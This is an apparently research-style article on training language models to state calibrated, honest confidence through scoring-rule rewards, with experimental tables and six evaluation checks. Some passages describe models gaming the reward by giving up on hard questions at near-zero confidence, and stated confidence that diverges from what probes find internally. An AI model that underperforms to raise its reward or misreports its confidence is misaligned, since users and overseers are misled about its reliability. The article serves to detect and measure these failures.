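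With this baseline, the number of answers needed does not depend on how steep the reward is. For a small error *e*, any smooth strictly proper reward needs about 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² answers, because a steeper reward increases the signal and its noise in the same proportion. Steepness matters when something else competes with the signal, such as the point for correctness or a KL penalty that pulls the report back towards what the starting model would report.

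GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If all the responses to a question are right, or all are wrong, this cancels the point for correctness and leaves only the differences between reports. In a group with both right and wrong answers, correctness still accounts for most of the difference in reward.

Training must also pool evidence across many questions, because a thousand attempts at one question provide only one independent outcome if the model gives the same answer every time. It can do so because the same parameters produce the report on every question.

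Tan and colleagues trained their smallest model on 256,000 responses, over 500 updates that each used 64 questions with eight responses per question. Even if every response had *p* = 0.7 and stated either 70% or 80%, collecting the 9,500 of each needed to separate the two reports would take about 37 updates. Separating 70% from 75% would take more responses than the whole run contains.

### From a flat reward to a steep one

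The same experiments included a series of eight rewards that runs from correctness-only, through correctness plus Brier, to the Brier-log hybrid. The rewards between these three come from two families, each with a setting *k*. In the Overconfidence-*k* family, the steepness is proportional to 1/(1/*k* + *c*), so it is greatest at low confidence. In the Underconfidence-*k* family, it is proportional to 1/(1/*k* + 1 − *c*), so it is greatest at high confidence. Both families approach correctness plus Brier as *k* approaches 0. As *k* grows, Overconfidence-*k* approaches correctness-only and Underconfidence-*k* approaches the hybrid. All eight rewards give 1 for a correct answer at full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer at zero confidence.

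Overconfidence-1000 is strictly proper but nearly flat over most of the confidence scale. A correct answer earns 0.76 at a stated confidence of 10%, 0.97 at 50% and 0.999 at 90%. A wrong answer at full confidence loses 0.17, compared with 1 under correctness plus Brier. Separating 70% from 80% by one standard error would take about 430,000 independent samples of each.

The next table gives the average loss at *p* = 0.7 for two dishonest reports, and then results for Qwen2.5-3B on the BigMath mathematics dataset. Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative number means underconfidence.

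| Reward | Loss for stating 0.6 | Loss for stating 0.8 | Overconfidence, all | Easy | Hard | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 4 | 66 | 0.53 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 18 | −6 | 49 | 0.67 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.0056 | 0.0049 | 4 | −15 | 29 | 0.75 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.0079 | 0.0073 | 2 | −16 | 24 | 0.77 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 2 | −9 | 19 | 0.82 |
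| Underconfidence-1 | 0.0119 | 0.0132 | 2 | −10 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.0136 | 0.0173 | −4 | −12 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.0137 | 0.0216 | 1 | −10 | 17 | 0.85 |

Overconfidence-4 is about half as steep as the Brier score at 0.7, which was enough to bring average confidence close to average accuracy. But the model still overstated its chances on hard problems by 29 points and understated them on easy ones by 15. Steeper rewards further reduced the error on hard problems, although the overall average hardly changed. AUROC also rose, which means the reported confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better.

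Tan and colleagues describe the Overconfidence-1000 model on BigMath as "slightly less overconfident" than the correctness-only model, though the drop from 32 points to 18 is sizeable. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on HotpotQA overconfidence was 33 points under both rewards. On DeepMath, the weak signal reduced overconfidence from 57 points to 8, but the model had mostly learned to state about 50%. Its mean confidence stayed between 50% and 52% on easy, medium and hard problems, while its accuracy ranged from 39% to 53%. Its AUROC was 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished the problems it got right from those it got wrong.

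On the other three datasets, AUROC improved little beyond Overconfidence-4. On HotpotQA, even the hybrid left 11 points of overconfidence. Part of this may be because the test questions are all hard, while the training questions also include easy and medium ones.

The larger Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B showed a similar pattern on HotpotQA-Modified. Overconfidence fell from 38 points to 21 for Qwen3-4B and from 59 to 9 for Gemma 4 E2B when the reward changed from correctness-only to Overconfidence-4. There was no steady trend past Overconfidence-4. Qwen3-4B showed no trend on DeepMath, which Tan and colleagues attribute to invalidly formatted responses. These made up more than half of its test responses under three of the rewards.

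In the correctness-only runs, the reward did not depend on stated confidence, so it had no steepness. Qwen2.5-3B's average stated confidence still rose, from between 81% and 95% before training, depending on the dataset, to between 97% and 99% afterwards. One correctness-only run instead settled near 10% confidence, as did the run with correctness plus Brier described earlier. A repeat of the correctness-only run, from the same starting model and on the same questions, ended at 97%.

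Where a reward is steep also affects how quickly reports improve. On DeepMath, confidence generally came to match accuracy sooner under the rewards closer to the hybrid in the series, but not under the hybrid itself. Tan and colleagues think the hybrid was an exception because it penalises errors only lightly when both the stated confidence and the chance of success are low. Near zero it is about half as steep as the Brier score, and DeepMath problems are hard for this model.

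### When errors cost less on one side

The Brier score penalises equal errors in either direction equally. Under the hybrid, a model with *p* = 0.7 loses 0.022 by stating 80% and 0.014 by stating 60%. The reward gets steeper as confidence rises, so overstating confidence loses more reward than understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues call this an underconfidence bias and prove that the whole Underconfidence family has it. The Overconfidence family has the opposite bias, but the honest report is still the unique optimum in every case.

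Under any strictly proper reward, a model that thinks its success probability *p* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8 does best by stating 0.7, because the expected reward for a given report is linear in *p*. Uncertainty about *p* itself therefore doesn't give the model an incentive to err towards the side where errors lose less reward, contrary to what Tan and colleagues suggest.

The argument does work for a model that can't report exactly the probability it aims for. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the model's report is equally likely to land 10 points above or below its target. Its best target is 70% under the Brier score, about 67% under the hybrid and about 71% under Overconfidence-1000. These shifts are small compared with the 18 to 33 points of overconfidence that Overconfidence-1000 left on BigMath and HotpotQA. More likely, the model started out very overconfident and the reward was too shallow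 to correct it.

### Paying a forecaster to gather evidence

So far *p* has depended on the information the model already has. A forecaster can often learn more before reporting, and a reward can make that worthwhile. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) distinguishes the accuracy of a forecast from its precision. A forecast is accurate in this sense if it matches the forecaster's belief, so a forecaster who knows nothing about a coin and says 50% is accurate. One who has flipped the coin a thousand times and says 70% is equally accurate but more precise. Every strictly proper reward encourages accuracy, but some encourage much more precision than others.

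In their model, a coin has an unknown chance *p* of landing heads, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The forecaster can flip it as often as desired at a fixed cost per flip, then reports a probability for one final flip. After *n* flips, one more raises the expected reward by about *p*(1 − *p*) × steepness/(2*n*²). The forecaster stops when this gain falls below the cost, which happens after about

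*n* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) × steepness / (2 × cost per flip))

flips. Under the Brier score, with *p* = 0.7 and a cost of 0.0001 per flip, that is 46 flips and a typical error of about 7 points. Sixteen times the steepness would buy four times as many flips and halve the error. Here the scale of the reward does matter, because the cost of a flip stays the same when the reward grows. Where the reward is flat, extra flips add nothing and the forecaster has no reason to pay for them.

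To compare rewards fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that a perfect forecaster earns 1 on average and one who makes no flips earns 0. As the cost per flip approaches zero, the expected error becomes proportional to an index:

∫ from 0 to 1 of (*x*(1 − *x*)/steepness at *x*)^(1/4) d*x*

The index is 0.279 for the Brier score, 0.260 for the logarithmic score and 0.253 for the best possible rule, where lower is better. The Brier score therefore leaves about 11% more error than the optimum, and the logarithmic score about 3% more. The fourth root keeps these differences small, so once a reward is reasonably steep everywhere, the choice of formula makes a modest difference in this model.

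When error is measured by its average size, the best rule is strictly proper and about 11 times as steep at 0.9 as at 0.5. If the aim is instead to avoid very large errors, the best rule approaches one that is steepest at 0.5, where a given number of flips leaves the most uncertainty.

The theory is about rational forecasters, not language models. For a model, the nearest equivalent to a flip may be checking the answer again before stating a confidence, with a token limit or length penalty to discourage extra checks. If so, a flat reward gives the model no reason to use tokens to refine its confidence, although the model may still check its work to get the answer right.

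### When a V-shaped reward is best

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) reaches a different optimum because its forecaster chooses only whether or not to make an effort. The problem came from peer grading, where students predict the marks that teaching staff will give and need a reason to read the work carefully. The reward has to stay between 0 and 1, and the best reward maximizes the difference between the expected score with effort and without it.

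For a single yes-or-no event, the optimal reward is V-shaped, like the reward for being on the right side of 0.5. The tip of the V is at the *prior mean*, the probability a forecaster would report after making no effort. It is therefore a threshold reward, which is only weakly proper.

Suppose the prior mean is 0.7 and effort would move the forecaster's estimate to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. The optimal rule, which is V-shaped, gives a report above 0.7 a score of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It gives a report below 0.7 a score of 4/7 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected score is 0.70 without effort and 0.843 with it, a gain of 0.143. Under the Brier score, shifted to run from 0 to 1, the same effort raises the expected score by only 0.04. A forecaster who needs a gain of at least 0.1 to make the effort would make it under the V-shaped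 rule but not under the Brier score.

The V-shaped rule rewards effort most strongly by putting all its steepness at one point, so it can't train precise reports. The best reward for encouraging effort can therefore be different from the one that best trains precision.

Li and colleagues note that mixing in any share of a strictly proper rule, however small, makes the V-shaped rule strictly proper. But a very small share does little to train precise reports. If the Brier score makes up 1% of the mixture, a forecaster who believes 90% but reports 80% loses 0.0001 points on average. It takes about 18 million independent samples of each report for that difference to equal one standard error.

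The two theories disagree because they describe different decisions. A forecaster who can keep flipping needs a reward for each further refinement, so the reward must be steep wherever the current estimate lies. If the forecaster instead makes one all-or-nothing decision, the reward needs a single large incentive at the prior mean. The designer then has to know that mean, which for a language model differs from question to question.

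This favours the Brier score as a default. Li and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily far from the optimum in a particular setting. In the example, its disadvantage grows from about 3.6 times to 71 times when the amount that effort moves the forecaster falls from 20 points to one. But among rules that must work without knowledge of the setting, it is within a constant factor of the best.

### Whole-number percentages

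If a model can state only whole percentages, its best report is one of the two allowed values on either side of *p*. Under the Brier score, this rounding worsens the expected score by at most 0.005², or 0.000025. For a model that states only multiples of ten percent, the maximum is 0.0025.

The figures a model is allowed to report therefore rarely limit its precision. Choosing between 70% and 71% takes thousands of graded answers, even when the grader scores both figures on every answer. A developer who wants reports accurate to within a few points will gain more from additional questions and a better baseline than from letting the model use decimals.

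## How to check that a trained model reports honestly and precisely

Only the honest report maximizes a strictly proper reward in expectation, but training may stop well short of that maximum, so the trained model still needs testing. The six checks below are ordered so that each catches a failure the earlier ones can miss. They should use questions the model did not see in training and the prompt it will be deployed with. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, yet most benchmarks measure it with a single template.

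### Plot the stated confidences

The first check is to count how often the model states each figure. A model that uses only one or two figures has not learned to report precisely, however good its other scores are.

Models often report the same few confidence figures. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible figures, and its three most frequent figures made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions but was right on only 79% of those.

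Such clusters may have a cause other than the reward. Dai and Wang found that models still preferred round numbers on odd scales, such as 0 to 73, which suggests a habit learned from text. Plotting the starting model's figures as well will show whether the habit was there before training with the reward. A cluster at a threshold used in the reward is more likely to come from the reward. When Che and colleagues made a Brier reward constant below a threshold, the learned confidence moved to that threshold.

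A wide spread of figures isn't enough either, since a model that wrote random numbers would have the widest spread of all.

### Read calibration and discrimination together

Suppose a model is right 63% of the time and always states 63% confidence. Its ECE is 0, which is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Anyone who looked only at the ECE would conclude that training had worked.

The Brier score contains both properties, and a little algebra separates them. Group the answers by the figure *c* that the model stated. Let *w* be a group's share of all answers and *q* the share of the group that is correct. The group's average Brier score is

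q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures miscalibration. The second is the score that the group would still have if the model had stated exactly *q*. Now let *a* be the accuracy over all answers. Averaged over the groups, q(1 − q) equals a(1 − a) minus the weighted variance of *q*, so

Brier score = Σ w(c − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the full derivation of this split, which Allan Murphy published in 1973. The first part is *reliability*, and lower is better. The second is *resolution*, which is higher when the model's figures sort its answers into groups with different success rates. The third depends only on accuracy.

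All three models in the next table are right 63% of the time.

| What the model states | Reliability | Resolution | a(1 − a) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 63% | 0 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for half, 36% for half, right at those rates | 0 | 0.073 | 0.233 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Always 100% | 0.137 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.370 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The last row matches the correctness-only model that Damani and colleagues tested on HotpotQA, which also had a Brier score of 0.37 and had an AUROC of 0.50. Their combined reward lowered the Brier score to 0.21. But a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.235, so roughly 0.135 of the 0.16 improvement came from correcting the general level of confidence and only about 0.025 from telling right answers from wrong ones.

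The split can also locate a fault. Ye and colleagues used it on the models they had trained with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The division had mostly damaged reliability and not resolution, so the problem was in the size of the reported probabilities. (If an evaluator pools neighbouring figures into bins, as they did, the split is approximate.)

### Compare accuracy at each level of difficulty

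A model that gives up on a question and states 0% confidence improves its calibration and often its discrimination, so a model that does this can score better on the previous check. Evaluators can detect this failure by measuring accuracy on hard questions separately. If hard questions make up a fifth of the test and accuracy on them falls from 21% to 10%, overall accuracy falls by only about two points, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

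Hard questions are the place to look because, under the Brier score alone, the average reward for a model's honest attempt has a slope of 2*p* − 1 with respect to its accuracy *p*. As Che and colleagues note, the slope is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so on those questions the model gains by becoming less accurate and reporting its lower accuracy. On easier questions it gains by becoming more accurate.

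The evaluator should sort the questions by how often the starting model gets them right, because sorting by the trained model's results would put every question it gave up on in the hardest group. Within each group, the evaluator should compare the trained model with one trained only on correctness. If accuracy is lower on the hard questions, reading the answers given with near-zero confidence can help explain why. Replies such as "Unknown" suggest that the model is giving up, while serious but mistaken attempts suggest that training has harmed its reasoning.

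### Test on tasks unlike the training set

A model may be well calibrated on familiar questions only because it has learned how often it gets that kind of question right. The table shows results for each of the six datasets on which Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models.

| Dataset | Accuracy, combined reward | AUROC, combined reward | ECE, combined reward | ECE, correctness-only |
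|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

On CommonsenseQA the correctness-only model looks far better calibrated, because it states 85% to 100% confidence on every question and about 90% of its answers are right. But its AUROC is 0.50, which means its stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues call the match between confidence and accuracy a spurious correlation. An evaluator who had tested only on CommonsenseQA would have picked the wrong model.

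ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The model's accuracy was 12% on SimpleQA, so its ECE of 0.34 there must be mostly overconfidence. Its accuracy was 91% on CommonsenseQA, so its ECE of 0.30 there must be mostly underconfidence. If all the errors on each dataset ran in the same direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The model seems to have stayed fairly close to the confidence level that suited its training questions. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy for each dataset, with its sign, makes this pattern visible.

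### Ask again, and add up the rival answers

Two tests of coherence need no reference answers. The first keeps the question, the reasoning and the answer fixed and has the model state its confidence several times. If the same answer gets 90% once and 50% the next time, a user who sees only one report learns little from it. Damani and colleagues ran this test on seven datasets with the model trained on the combined reward. The model wrote several uncertainty analyses for each answer, each ending in a confidence level, and for most answers these levels varied little. They varied noticeably more when the researchers sampled 16 complete responses to each question, so that the reasoning and sometimes the answer changed. This is reasonable, since different solutions may deserve different confidence.

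In the second test, the model answers a question several times. The evaluator averages the model's confidence in each distinct answer, then adds up the averages. The total should not exceed 1, because only one answer can be right. If "Canberra" averages 0.75 and "Sydney" 0.50, the total is 1.25, so at least one of these averages is too high, but the test doesn't show which.

On HotpotQA, the totals for the combined-reward model clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, both this model's totals and the correctness-only model's exceeded 1, but the combined-reward model's were much closer to 1.

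Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that totals exceed 1 partly because a model with little information about a claim tends to accept it just for appearing in the prompt. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to each of two birth years, 1980 and 1990, for an actor who rarely appeared in its training data. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, taking the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The totals were higher on average for questions the model got wrong, so a high total is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, even before anyone grades it. They add that such confidences may not be strictly irrational, because each one is a response to a different prompt.

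Passing these tests proves little by itself. A model that always states 10% gives repeatable figures, and its totals exceed 1 only if it produces more than ten different answers. The evaluator also has to merge different wordings of the same answer, or it will count "NYC" and "New York City" as different answers.

### Count the answers in each bin

If the true success rate in a bin is *q* and the bin holds *n* independent answers, the observed share correct has a standard error of

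√(q(1 − q)/n).

For a gap of 5 points to equal two standard errors, *n* must be 4q(1 − q)/0.05².

| Success rate in the bin | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 400 |
| 70% | 336 |
| 90% | 144 |

With fewer than 336 answers, a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Even with 336, a check would detect a real 5-point gap only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 660 answers. Checking ten bins also raises the risk of a false alarm. In a perfectly calibrated model, the chance that at least one bin is off by two standard errors or more is greater than a third.

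These counts are for each bin, so checking a figure the model rarely reports takes a very large test. If only 2% of reports fall in the bin around 70%, collecting 336 of them takes 16,800 questions. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent, so Ye and colleagues compute their margins of error by resampling whole events with all their forecasts.

Chance also inflates ECE, because ECE averages the absolute sizes of the gaps, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel. With 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.03. The 0.03 that Damani and colleagues measured on 1,000 HotpotQA questions is therefore about as low as such a test can go. Chance matters more in smaller tests. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from 50 to 500, and ECE varied much more among the small ones.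 One way to keep enough answers in each bin is to limit the number of bins. One setting in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the cube root of the number of answers, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 answers and 20 for 8,000.

### Why a calibrated report may not be honest

A model can pass all six checks on average and still misreport. Calibration is measured across many answers, but an honest report has to match the model's information about each one. Suppose a model's information supports 90% for half its answers and 36% for the other half. If it states 63% every time, it is perfectly calibrated even though none of its reports match its information.

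Conversely, reporting low confidence in a poorly supported guess may be entirely honest but of little use to someone who wants the answer. Damani and colleagues show a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, from which they had removed both relevant paragraphs. The remaining text described some of his screen work, most of it French or Italian, but didn't give his nationality. The model answered "French" with 40% confidence, and the reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French".

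Ye and colleagues make this distinction precise for their forecasting agent. They compare three forecasts: the best one possible from the whole news archive at that date, the best one possible from the articles the agent actually found, and the one the agent states. The difference between the first two is the *information gap*, and the difference between the last two is the *reporting gap*. Under a strictly proper score, the agent's expected loss exceeds that of the first forecast by exactly the sum of the two gaps.

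For example, suppose the agent's articles support 70% for a group of events, but the agent states 80%. The full archive would support 90% for half of these events and 50% for the rest. With the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, matches the average of (0.9 − 0.8)² and (0.5 − 0.8)². A better reward for confidence can remove the 0.01, but the 0.04 will remain until the agent finds better articles.

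To see which gap the training had narrowed, they saved the articles the agent found before and after training and gave each set to several models that could not search. Scores range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
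| GLM-4.5-Air, after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |

Better articles improved the scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained GLM-4.5-Air scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, so most of the improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

The reporting gap reflects mistakes in reasoning as well as misreporting, because it compares the stated forecast with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same articles. A model that misreads an article and faithfully reports its mistaken conclusion still has a reporting gap. Separating the mistake from a misreport would require an independent measure of what the model itself concluded, and researchers have two main candidates for one.

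### What internal probes and repeated sampling can show

One possible check is a probe of the model's internal activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The best-calibrated probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time.

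The probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's advantage was in the scale of its figures, which it had learned from thousands of graded answers. That advantage does not show that the model had the right figure inside and wrote down another. A simple correction table for the stated figures, fitted to the same grades, might have done as well. On mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the stated confidence of a model trained with DCPO in this way, and its calibration error was then slightly lower than the probe's, 0.125 against 0.143.

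A higher AUROC is stronger evidence, because rescaling the figures without changing their order can't raise it. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe reached 0.783 and the stated confidence 0.691, and the probe still did better after the researchers excluded responses whose reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability. So that model's activations contain information about correctness that its reports don't include.

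Even so, a probe may pick out information that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction in the activations that predicts accuracy is at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence. The model may then report poorly because training never connected its reports to the useful signal. A better reward might fix this. We can conclude even less from a failed probe, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read. For instance, the linear probe of Damani and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their combined-reward model's reports did.

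The other way to estimate the model's real confidence is to sample repeatedly and take the share of responses that agree on an answer. This share depends on the sampling settings. Sarfati and colleagues drew ten forecasts for each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, agreement fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. If agreement measured how much relevant information the model had, it should not have halved while accuracy stayed the same. The answer a model is most likely to generate can also differ from the one it rates most likely to be correct. In the trivia experiment by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

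Repeated sampling is better at exposing bad reports than at confirming good ones. If a model gives five different answers to the same question and states 95% confidence in each, those confidence levels can't all be right, but a model that gives the same answer ten times may still be repeating a misconception.

A more direct test of honesty uses questions for which the evaluator can calculate *p*. Suppose the prompt explains that a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that four flips have produced three heads. The chance of heads on the next flip is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, and a model that predicts heads should state that figure. The evaluator can change the number of flips to check whether the model's confidence follows the evidence. A wrong figure could still be an arithmetic mistake, and a model that does well with coins may do worse with trivia,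 where nobody can calculate the right figure.
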